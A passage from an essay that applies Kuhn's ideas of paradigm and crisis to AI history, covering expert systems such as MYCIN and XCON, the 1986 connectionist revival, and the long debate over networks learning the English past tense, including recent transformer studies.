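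Fleck's evidence shows that symbolic AI dominated the field, but not that it gave the field a paradigm. Newell, McCarthy and Minsky could each have named the laboratories that mattered, but not a solved problem that all three took as the model for their work. Symbolic researchers also did not dominate from the start. Until about 1963 the Navy and the Army paid for perceptron research while the Air Force and the Navy paid for Newell and Simon's work, and the two schools met at the same conferences. That period is close to Kuhn's textbook case of rival schools competing before a field has a paradigm. Afterwards the field still had no common exemplar, but the schools no longer competed on equal terms. Kuhn's electricians came together because Franklin could explain the Leyden jar, whereas the SRI researchers moved to symbolic AI partly because new symbolic work on machine vision impressed them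 and partly because, as Rosen put it, "research money was running out".

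## Expert systems and the symbolic programme, 1965 to 1990

With neural networks out of favour, almost all AI researchers worked on symbolic methods. If symbolic AI was ever a normal science, it was in these years. In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings. DENDRAL relied on what chemists knew about molecules, whereas earlier symbolic programs had relied mostly on general search methods. Such knowledge-based programs became known as expert systems.

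### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) stated a belief that most symbolic researchers could accept despite their many disagreements. What they called the physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

A physical symbol system is a machine that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into larger structures called expressions. It can also create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if the machine can use it to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. An address-book entry in a spam filter designates a person, because the program treats that person's messages differently. The machine *interprets* an expression if the expression designates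 a process the machine can carry out. General-purpose computers come close to being physical symbol systems, and a machine defined by the language LISP comes closer still.

Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, with the same scope as human intelligence. They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They presented this as an empirical claim that could be false, and compared it to the cell doctrine in biology and plate tectonics in geology, short qualitative statements that set the terms for a whole science.

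AI researchers who disagreed about methods could all accept the physical symbol system hypothesis without taking sides, because programs built on logic, on rules of thumb or on many small modules are all physical symbol systems. The hypothesis also came with a way of working. Researchers chose a task that calls for intelligence and built a program to do it, much as followers of the germ theory chose a disease and looked for the germ. When Newell and Simon looked for competing hypotheses, they named only behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, and left out perceptrons. They judged both too vague and counted the lack of specific rivals as evidence for their own hypothesis.

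In Kuhn's terms, the hypothesis is like the belief that a gas consists of tiny moving particles. A community shares it, but it is not an exemplar, because accepting it does not show a student how to attack the next problem. A failed program could not refute the claim of sufficiency, since somebody might always organise a better one. But researchers still needed solved problems to copy, and the best candidate was a medical program called MYCIN.

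### How MYCIN worked

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes one rule, which states that if an organism is Gram-negative (it does not hold a certain dye), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

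The figure of 0.6 is a certainty factor, which the expert who supplied the rule chose on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). To apply a rule, the program multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. If a doctor was sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure that the organism was anaerobic, the conclusion had a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

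MYCIN worked backwards from the decision it had to make to the facts it needed, a method called backward chaining. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, traces the start of a consultation:

1. Rule 92 is the overall goal, which is to recommend treatment if there is an organism that requires it. The program has to establish whether there is one.
2. Under rule 90, an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. The program has to establish whether the organism is significant.
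3. Under rule 38, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. The program has to establish where the sample came from.
4. No rule supplies the site, so the program puts the question to the doctor.

If the doctor typed "blood", which is normally sterile, rule 38 applied and its conclusion became available to rule 90. If the doctor instead replied to a question by typing WHY, the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that had made this one necessary.

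Often several rules supported the same conclusion. Suppose that one rule supports *Bacteroides* with certainty *X* = 0.6 and another with certainty *Y* = 0.4. MYCIN combined them by the formula

*Z* = *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*) = 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

The first rule falls 0.4 short of full certainty, and the second closes four-tenths of that gap, giving a total of 0.76. The order of the rules does not matter, and the total never exceeds 1. But the formula also gives 0.76 when both rules depend on the same underlying fact, so that the second adds nothing new.

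*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that MYCIN's developers first turned to probability theory, then rejected a purely probabilistic reading of their numbers. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, their method, certainty factors, became the standard treatment of uncertainty in rule-based systems. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* later set out the method's limitations and showed that belief networks (diagrams showing which facts depend on which, with probabilities attached) overcome many of them. This is a good example of normal science because researchers shared a tool, found its faults and improved on it, and one of its inventors helped without giving up expert systems.

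### The blinded evaluation of 1979

An early trial of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret, because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues describe a more careful test in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

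Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The first two ratings count as acceptable here.

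| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
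| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5 percent. But it beat the best of them by only two ratings across ten cases, which suggests that it prescribed about as well as specialists. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case, four chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, and the other four rejected its advice because they would have added a second drug.

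The evaluation tested MYCIN by medical standards and did not compare it with other AI programs. The results could persuade doctors that MYCIN gave good advice, but they could not show a researcher in Minsky's laboratory that rules were a better approach than his own. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising doctors would accept the program, and hospitals never put it into routine use.

### XCON and the cost of writing rules

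The best-known commercial success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for Digital Equipment Corporation under the name R1. Digital sold computers with many optional parts, and its staff often left something out of an order. XCON checked each order, added missing components and worked out how the parts fitted together. Digital began using it in 1980, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig estimate in their standard AI textbook that by 1986 it was saving the company $40 million a year.

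Digital had to maintain XCON constantly. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that the program had grown to 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that it was becoming harder to change. This happened even though computer parts are an easy subject for rules, since the manufacturer knows what each part does.

Medical knowledge was harder to write down. A doctor explained a piece of it in English, and a programmer turned it into a LISP rule. Van Melle notes that doctors new to the system often had trouble with backward chaining. The simple format of the rules also did not always suit the complexity of medical decisions, though some doctors felt that writing rules had made their own thinking more consistent. Getting knowledge out of experts and into programs was slow, and researchers called this problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

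The rules also turned out to be less independent than the designers had hoped. They wanted anyone to be able to add or remove a rule without affecting the others. But one expert told Shortliffe's group that he would ask about the skin lesions typical of *Pseudomonas* only if he already suspected that organism. The program therefore had to try the other rules about the organism's identity before this one, and the group had to write a special mechanism for such cases.

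MYCIN's rules also left out the reasons behind them. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight, but the program had no record that the drug stains growing teeth. When researchers tried to use the rules for teaching, they were surprised by how little the program's explanations helped students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) argues that a program is easier to understand and modify if its designers also write down this underlying knowledge.

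Expert systems could also make absurd mistakes just outside the area their rules covered, a weakness researchers called brittleness. In a 1984 essay, John McCarthy noted that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first. Koch and Peterson retell a story about another medical program that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the connection between such diseases and a patient's sex.

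### Anomaly or commercial disappointment?

Investors put large sums into companies that promised expert systems for ambitious tasks such as medical diagnosis. Japan had begun a ten-year national project to build computers for AI, and DARPA responded with a programme worth about $1 billion. Koch and Peterson cite a history commissioned by DARPA, which reports that the agency's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged progress partly by how nervous the speaker was and how the other grant-holders in the room reacted.

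Funding ran out in the late 1980s. Start-ups closed, unconditional grants disappeared and researchers left for industry. John Makhoul, who worked on speech recognition, recalled that "AI" had become "a dirty word". Koch and Peterson attribute the collapse to the limits of expert systems, exaggerated expectations and changes in the market, including competition from cheaper personal computers. They do not measure how much each contributed.

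Brittleness comes much closer to being an anomaly in Kuhn's sense than competition from cheaper computers, which is not an anomaly because it has no bearing on whether intelligence consists of rules. The builders of expert systems expected knowledge to divide into separate rules, and expected to improve a program by adding more of them. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck and the programs' absurd mistakes went against that expectation. The commercial pressure does not count against this reading, since Copernicus was also troubled by a practical problem, the calendar.

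In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense. He thought expert systems failed because they contained too little knowledge. Ross Quinlan developed programs that derived rules from examples, partly to avoid the bottleneck of getting them from experts. Others looked for better ways to represent the knowledge behind the rules. This variety of approaches looks a little like the multiplying versions of a theory that Kuhn took as a sign of crisis.

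But some of the loudest critics had never taken MYCIN as their model. Minsky and Roger Schank, a leading researcher on language, both worked in the symbolic tradition, and by 1984 they were warning the public that expert systems were fifteen-year-old technology. They still believed in symbols but objected to a rival approach within their own school. Brittleness was therefore an anomaly for one way of building symbolic programs, but not a crisis for the physical symbol system hypothesis, which did not imply that writing the rules would be quick or inexpensive.

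### Normality and crisis according to Partridge and Wilks

Partridge and Wilks (1986) asked whether AI showed signs of what Kuhn called normal science or of crisis. Their report, *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, became a book chapter in 1990. They found normality in the simple expert systems that software companies were producing, which worked well enough on straightforward tasks. They added that "crisis and pathology are even easier to find".

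The crisis Partridge and Wilks had in mind was about method. Leading computer scientists such as Edsger Dijkstra and Tony Hoare wanted programmers to specify a problem completely and then prove that their program solved it. Working software engineers had mostly dropped the proof, but still expected a complete specification and a clear test of whether each result was right. AI researchers had traditionally run a program, understood what it did, then debugged and edited it. Partridge and Wilks thought that many of these researchers had come to suspect their own method and were trying to meet the engineers' standard.

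They thought the standard could not work for much of AI, most clearly for natural language. However carefully someone defines the set of meaningful sentences, an ordinary speaker can produce a meaningful sentence outside it. A complete specification is therefore impossible, and one can ask only that a program's answers be adequate. They called for a more disciplined version of AI's own method and listed techniques that researchers still had to develop for it.

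This crisis is strange by Kuhn's standards. Partridge and Wilks themselves say that it did not come from results that contradicted a theory. In his Postscript, Kuhn says that one specialty can cause a crisis in another through a new instrument or law, but the software engineers had brought AI neither.

Their finding of normality also needs qualifying. They group simple expert systems with conventional software engineering because the builders of such systems assume they can specify in advance what the program should do. On this analysis, the most orderly work in symbolic AI was orderly because it had become conventional software engineering.

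### Dhar's four paradigms

In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) treats expert systems as the first of four paradigms in the field's history. Dhar identifies an exemplar for each paradigm and, for each of the first three, an obstacle that the next one helped to overcome.

| Paradigm | Added source of knowledge | Exemplar | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Human experts | Rules | Getting knowledge out of experts |
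| Machine learning | Databases | Rules or networks learned from data | Choosing and preparing the features of the data |
| Deep learning | Images, sound and other raw input | Networks of many layers | Training for one application at a time |
| General intelligence | Almost everything | Large networks trained in advance | Common sense and trust, still open |

If these were paradigms in Kuhn's sense, most of the changes between them should follow a crisis, and researchers should give up the old approach after each change. The move from expert systems to machine learning comes closest to this pattern. Progress had stalled, funding had disappeared, and many researchers turned to learning from data. But Dhar also credits better databases, the internet and the growing supply of data, which drew people to the new methods whether or not the old ones had failed. Quinlan's work began as a repair to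 expert systems, and Dhar includes learned rules among the exemplars for the second paradigm. Companies also kept using hand-written rules.

Dhar describes no crisis before deep learning. Preparing features by hand was cumbersome and expensive, but the people who did it did not doubt that machines should learn from data. Deep learning is itself a form of machine learning. Its users gave up much of the hand preparation but still adjusted a model to reduce its errors on examples.

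The change from deep learning to "general intelligence" looks even less like a revolution. The new systems are still deep networks, trained on far more material and usable for many tasks. Kuhn's revolutions do not simply add to what came before, but Dhar puts a plus sign in front of the later paradigms' sources of knowledge and capabilities, meaning "in addition to the previous case".

Some of the mismatch comes from how Dhar uses "paradigm" and "exemplar". The later version of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, in *Communications of the ACM*, uses "paradigm" generically for the theories and methods a community accepts, and allows an old paradigm to coexist with a new one. Dhar's exemplars are kinds of representation, such as rules or networks, whereas Kuhn's are concrete solved problems. Dhar's sequence usefully describes how people removed one bottleneck after another, and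 it contains at most one revolution, the move from hand-written rules to machine-learned models.

### The six questions

The builders of expert systems came close to normal science for about ten years, but symbolic AI as a whole did not.

1. *Is there a shared exemplar?* The builders of expert systems had one in MYCIN. Its developers took out the medical rules and kept the rest as a tool called EMYCIN, which other people filled with rules about lung disease and structural engineering. This is close to the way Huygens built on Galileo's pendulum. Researchers in vision, planning and language had models of their own. Newell (1983) noted that the field's successful ideas were usually embedded in working systems, and that outsiders and some insiders complained that AI had no theory worthy of the name.

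2. *Do researchers still argue over foundations?* People who built routine systems had little reason to. Academic researchers still argued about whether a program could be a theory and whether AI needed a method of its own. Roger Needham, whose view Partridge summarises in *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?*, compared AI to chemical engineering and advised his colleagues to stop worrying about foundations. He would not have needed to say so in a settled field.

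3. *Do the rivals share standards of success?* Expert systems had clear standards, but these came from outside AI, from doctors in MYCIN's case and from a manufacturer in XCON's. The symbolic schools had no common way to compare their own approaches. McCarthy used a presidential address in 1984 to call for more rigorous evaluation, and four years later Paul Cohen and Adele Howe were still explaining how to do it.

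4. *Does the work consist of puzzles that people expect to have solutions?* Adding a new disk drive to XCON was a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, since engineers knew what a correct configuration looked like. Improving the treatment of uncertainty was another. Writing down common sense was not, because nobody could say how many rules it would take or when the job would be finished.

5. *How do researchers treat failures?* The builders of expert systems usually blamed a missing or faulty rule. MYCIN's developers worked on a program that would help an expert add a rule on the spot when a consultation went wrong. This is how Kuhn's normal scientists behave, and it worked as long as the gaps were few. Critics from other symbolic schools took the same mistakes as evidence against the whole approach.

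6. *What became of the losing side?* Many of its members went into industry, and rule-based programs carried on there as ordinary business software. Symbolic methods also survived in specialties such as theorem proving. There is a possible Kuhn loss as well. A doctor could ask MYCIN for the rule behind any question, whereas Dhar points out that the knowledge in a neural network is spread across its connections and much harder to interpret. Researchers still work on explaining networks, so they have not abandoned the problem, and MYCIN's own explanations stopped at the rule and left out the medicine behind it.

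## The English past tense and the connectionist revival of 1986

Connectionism came back while companies were still buying expert systems. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their research group published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes on networks of simple units. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the book sold six thousand copies on its first day. They also quote Paul Smolensky, a member of the group, who wrote that connectionism had grown in about five years from "an obscure cult" into a movement whose conferences were starting to look like pep rallies.

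One chapter was about how children learn to say "walked" and "went", and psychologists and linguists argued about it for decades. The argument is a good test of incommensurability because the two schools worked on the same task and agreed on most of the data, whereas in the perceptron dispute they mostly worked on different tasks. If they still could not settle the argument, the likely reason is that they wanted different things from an answer.

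### Backpropagation

Backpropagation trains hidden units, the ones between input and output, which the perceptron groups had been unable to train. It starts from the error at the output and calculates how much a small change in each connection would reduce that error, moving back through the network one layer at a time.

A chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output unit has a weight of 0.5 on the first connection and 0.4 on the second. Each unit passes on what it receives. If the input is 1, the hidden unit's value is 0.5 and the output is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.8. Raising the second weight raises the output by 0.5 times as much, because the hidden unit's value is 0.5. Raising the first weight raises the output by only 0.4 times as much, because the effect passes through the second weight. The program changes each weight in proportion to the error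 and to that weight's effect. With a step size of 0.5, the second weight rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the first by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16. The output is now 0.66 × 0.6 = 0.396, which is closer to 1, and the program repeats the steps.

Real networks also pass each unit's total through a smooth S-shaped curve. Without some curve, several layers could do no more than one. Rosenblatt's all-or-nothing threshold would not work here, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the unit's output unchanged. Rosenblatt had described a probabilistic procedure for sending errors backwards in 1962, and several people worked out the modern method before Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

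The past-tense network, which people argued about more than any other during the revival, was a perceptron. It had a single layer of adjustable connections and learned by Rosenblatt's rule rather than by backpropagation.

### A network for "walked" and "went"

Children learn the English past tense in roughly three stages. At first they use a few common past forms, mostly irregular ones such as "came", "went" and "took", and usually get them right. Later they start adding *-ed* to verbs they have never heard in the past tense. If an adult persuades them that "rick" is an action, they will say that somebody "ricked". They also say "goed" and "comed", although they used to say "went" and "came". Over several years the correct irregular forms return. Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped because accuracy on irregular verbs falls and then rises.

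Many linguists took the second stage as evidence that the child had acquired a rule that the mind stores and applies even though the child cannot state it. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland proposed that the child might have no such stored rule. They compared the mind to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing on each other, and the wax contains no statement of the rule.

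Rumelhart and McClelland first showed the idea in a network with eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap the last, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. There are 18 patterns, and they made one an exception: 1-4-7 stays 1-4-7. They trained the network on this exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, and it got each output unit right about 90 percent of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it was applying the rule to the exception, which it had handled well before. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it was nearly always right. The network had gone through the child's three stages because the 17 regular patterns pushed its weights one way and the exception pushed them the other.

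Real verbs needed a code for sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland began by splitting each word into overlapping triples, so that "cat" becomes *#ka*, *kat* and *at#*, where # marks the edge of the word. But with 35 different sounds there are 35³ = 42,875 possible triples, and connecting every input triple to every output triple would take almost two billion connections. They therefore described the triples by broader features, such as a stop consonant followed by a vowel and another stop. This left 460 input units and 460 output units, with 460 × 460 = 211,600 connections. Each output unit added up the weights from the active input units to get a total *n*, and switched on with probability

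*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*n* − *θ*)/*T*))

where *θ* is its threshold and *T* sets how random the choice is.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds they added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and continued with all 420. Performance on the irregular verbs then dropped, but later recovered. By the end, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012), the network worked well for almost all of the 420 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland then tested it on 86 new verbs. It set roughly nine in ten output features correctly for the regular verbs and somewhat fewer for the irregular ones.

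### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a paper of more than a hundred pages. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) reviews its main objections.

The first problem was that the network was not good at the past tense. By Pinker and Prince's estimate, it ranked the correct form first for only about 67 percent of verbs. It could do this badly while getting nine features in ten right, because a few wrong features are enough to turn one word into another. Rumelhart and McClelland had also made the task easier by choosing a few likely past forms for each test verb by hand and picking the one closest to the network's output. Some of the errors were unlike anything children say. The network turned "eat" into "ated" and "ping" into "pang", whereas children rarely treat a regular verb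 as irregular.

The criticism also covered the network's code for sounds, which broke each word into triples. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, though they differ only in the order of two sounds. In the Australian language Oykangand, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but both words produce the same set of triples, so the network could not tell them apart. Yet it could easily have learned to say every verb backwards, turning "brag" into "garb", which no human language does.

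The most damaging objection concerned the cause of the U-shape. The network's performance dipped when Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly added hundreds of regular verbs to a few irregular ones. They thought a child's vocabulary changed in a similar way, but Pinker and Prince cited studies in which regular verbs make up a constant share of the verbs parents use. If those studies are right, the U-shape came from how Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network.

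Pinker and Prince proposed that speakers form the past tense with a rule and a memory. A speaker first looks for a stored form, such as "went", which blocks the rule if it is found. Otherwise the speaker adds *-ed*. A child who says "goed" has learned the rule but cannot yet recall "went" reliably. The rule also works for verbs that resemble no others, such as "out-Gorbachev". People extend irregular patterns by resemblance, however, and may accept "splung" as the past of an invented verb "spling". Pinker and Prince explained this by letting the memory work by association, much as a network does, so they defended a symbolic rule only for regular verbs.

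### Can a network explain why thoughts come in families?

In the same year, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published a more general argument that does not depend on how well any particular network performs.

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Abilities like these come in families, a fact that Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity.
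2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts. Both thoughts contain the same three parts in a different arrangement, and a mind that can build one can build the other.
3. In a symbolic system, expressions have parts and the system's operations respond to how the parts fit together, so systematicity is to be expected.
4. In a network, one unit may stand for John loving the girl and another for the girl loving John, and nothing requires a network with the first to have the second. Someone can build a network that has both, but can just as easily build one that does not, so being a network does not explain systematicity.
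5. Connectionists can respond by giving their networks representations with parts and operations that respond to them. But then, Fodor and Pylyshyn said, they have only described how the brain runs a symbolic system.

Smolensky answered that there is a third possibility, and later gave it a mathematical form. Each thing and each role gets a list of numbers, and multiplying the two lists binds the thing to the role. Let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). Multiplying every number for John by every number for the lover gives one grid, and doing the same for the girl as the loved one gives another. The thought is the sum of the two:

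| Grid | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| The girl as loved one | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| John loves the girl (sum) | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| The girl loves John | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

Four units can hold the four numbers in the sum. No single unit stands for John, but his numbers can be recovered from all four. Multiplying each row of the sum by (1, 1), adding the products and halving each total gives the numbers for the lover, (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which are John's. A network that can represent one of the two thoughts has what it needs to represent the other. Smolensky held that the parts are real at one level of description, while the process that produces behaviour runs on the individual units and follows symbolic rules only approximately. He compared this to the relation between Newton's mechanics and quantum mechanics.

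Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that parts which exist only in a mathematical decomposition cannot cause anything, whereas a symbol in a computer's memory can. They also said that Smolensky had shown how a network could be systematic but had not explained why it would have to be. The second objection applies to symbolic systems too, since a programmer can easily write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". Ruling this out requires assuming a suitable grammar as well as symbols, and Smolensky's network needs a similar assumption about roles. The argument does not show that networks could never represent structure. It was reasonable to demand an explanation of why human thought is systematic, but neither school had fully provided one.

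### The verbs again, from 2018 to 2026

Kirov and Cotterell returned to the past tense with an encoder-decoder, a design that engineers had developed for machine translation. One network reads the sounds of a verb in order, and a second writes out the past tense one sound at a time, looking back at the first as it goes. This removes the trouble with triples, since the network can represent words of any length and knows the order of their sounds. They used 4,039 verbs, trained the network on 80 percent of them and held back a tenth for the final test. (They say that the 1986 study had held nothing back, but the 506 verbs they count for it are the 420 used in training plus the 86 new ones.)

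The network got 98.9 percent of the new regular verbs right and 28.6 percent of the new irregular ones. A rule-learning program by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes got all of the regular verbs right and none of the irregular ones. When the network got an irregular verb wrong, it produced something like "throwed", which is what a person who had never heard "threw" would probably say. Blends like "ated" had disappeared, though "drawl" did become "drooled". A single network could also learn four verb forms together, which answered Pinker and Prince's objection that connectionists would need a separate network for each form and so could not use what the forms have in common.

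Kirov and Cotterell kept the training verbs the same and found no overall U-shape, though individual verbs wavered. For "cling", the network switched between "clinged" and "clung" several times before settling on "clung". Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, got a clearer U-shape by replacing verbs with a curve. The network had to learn a smooth wave with one stretch raised by 0.8. Its predictions for that stretch rose to about 0.65 above the plain wave, fell to 0.43 above it while the network learned the rest, and then approached 0.8. The fall was about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5 percent of the examples and close to zero when they made up 40 percent. On one of the four curves Sabatelli tried, the predictions hardly fell at all. A network can therefore go through the three stages without any change in its training examples. This does not show that children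 go through them for the same reason, because a raised stretch of a curve is very different from an irregular form such as "went".

Invented verbs have been harder for the networks. Kirov and Cotterell compared their network's preferences with those of people asked for the past tense of verbs such as "rife", and reported correlations of 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, better than Albright and Hayes's program. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of network 20 times from different random starting weights. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones, so how closely a network matched people depended heavily on its starting weights. Corkery and her colleagues then treated 50 trained networks as 50 people and pooled their answers, but Albright and Hayes's program still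 fitted the human data best on six of eight measures. Stopping the training early improved the networks' fit, but they then got only 6.5 percent of real irregular verbs right.

This result does not vindicate Pinker and Prince. Albright and Hayes's program has many rules of different strengths for both regular and irregular verbs, and they designed their experiment to show that people's confidence in *-ed* also varies with the sound of the verb. That goes against the idea of one all-or-nothing rule. In Kirov and Cotterell's tests, the program never chose an irregular form for a real verb, even one it had seen in training. People can handle both invented and real verbs, but the program with rules did better on invented ones and the network did better on real ones.

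More recent tests use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Spanish has verbs like *poner*, whose irregular stem appears in *pongo* ("I put") and throughout the present subjunctive (*ponga*, *pongas*). *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) found that transformers over-extend this pattern, while people underlearn it. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared networks with 107 Spanish speakers who were given two forms of an invented verb and asked for a third. The networks learned the pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to invented ones as the speakers did.

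Large language models have also been tested on forming the plurals of invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) found that the number of people who speak a language predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. A likely reason is that larger communities write more text for the models to learn from. If so, the result is some evidence for Rumelhart and McClelland's view that such abilities grow out of many examples, but it also shows a difference between the models and children, who learn the plural even in languages with few speakers.

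### Facts and explanations

The two sides could settle the factual parts of their dispute because they accepted the same evidence. Networks can learn the past tense of real verbs almost perfectly, without the strange errors that the 1986 network made. It is still unclear whether any network treats new words as people do, and most of the evidence suggests that the networks tried so far do not. Both sides accept invented words as a fair test, a method that the psychologist Jean Berko introduced in 1958.

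The other part concerned what would count as an explanation. In a reply to questions from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince denied ever having said that networks could not learn the past tense in principle. They wanted to know which theory was true of people. In another version of the reply, Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that connectionists could either defend particular simple networks, which make interesting predictions but explain only some things, or retreat to networks powerful enough to learn anything, which explain nothing until somebody says what rules they implement. By this standard, Kirov and Cotterell's 98.9 percent does not answer the original question. Kirov and Cotterell acknowledge this. They set aside whether networks use rules, remark that any system that picks up predictable patterns could be called rule-governed, and admit that they cannot tell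 whether their network has one route or two.

Pinker and Prince used "rule" to mean something in the head that produces speech, while Rumelhart and McClelland used it to mean a summary of what speakers do. This resembles the quarrel over what Copernicus's critics meant by "earth", but it is a mild case, because each side could state the other's position accurately and experiments have begun to address the question that divided them. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines how language models choose between "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of the next word. It finds that the models represent the relevant feature of that sound along a single direction in the space of numbers that stand for words. It then invents words that differ only along that direction. If a model's choice follows the difference, the model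 is using the feature and not just remembering which article goes with which word. This kind of experiment could answer a complaint from 1988, quoted in Hosier's *Pinker & Prince*, that nobody had worked out which properties of the past-tense network were responsible for its successes and failures.

### Kuhn's ducks, geese and swans

Kuhn had already taken a position on rules and examples in his 1974 essay *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*. He described a boy called Johnny who walks through a zoo with his father. Johnny already knows what a bird is. His father points out a swan, Johnny calls the next large bird a swan too, and his father says that it is a goose. After a few more corrections, Johnny can tell swans, geese and ducks apart as well as his father can, though nobody has given him a definition and he might not be able to say what a swan is.

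Kuhn had begun to model this on a computer. The machine receives each bird as a string of digits. It transforms each digit by a function that depends on the digit's position in the string, and the results fix a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are digits. Birds whose points lie close together count as similar. The machine learns which birds belong together and which do not, and it adjusts the functions until the swans cluster together, with empty space between them and the geese.

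A philosopher could then draw a boundary round each cluster and call the one round the swans Johnny's rule for swans. Kuhn thought this would change what Johnny knows. A tight boundary may exclude the next swan, while a loose one covers the empty space between clusters and so loses the information that no birds fall halfway between swans and geese. Every new swan may require a new boundary, whereas Johnny can recognise swans by similarity without one. Kuhn made the same point about physicists. Two sets of rules may fit everything a community has done so far and still give different answers to the next problem. The two programs for the past tense illustrate this, since both handle most real verbs but give different answers for invented ones.

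Kuhn's machine was not a connectionist network, but it learned in much the same way, from labelled examples that gradually changed what it treated as similar. This is why some philosophers have found connectionism appealing. Paul Churchland argued in 1989 that learning a theory means adjusting the connections in one's brain until new cases fall near familiar prototypes, and he applied this to Kuhn's paradigms. Andersen, Barker and Chen hold that research on concepts in cognitive science directly supports Kuhn's mature position. But this does not make connectionism a paradigm for AI, because a theory about how scientists learn from exemplars can be right even if the people who study networks share no exemplar. Kuhn himself was cautious about generalising from Johnny's case. He doubted that people acquire much of their knowledge with so little help from verbal generalisations, and he thought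 boundaries and rules were useful.

### How contemporaries judged the revival

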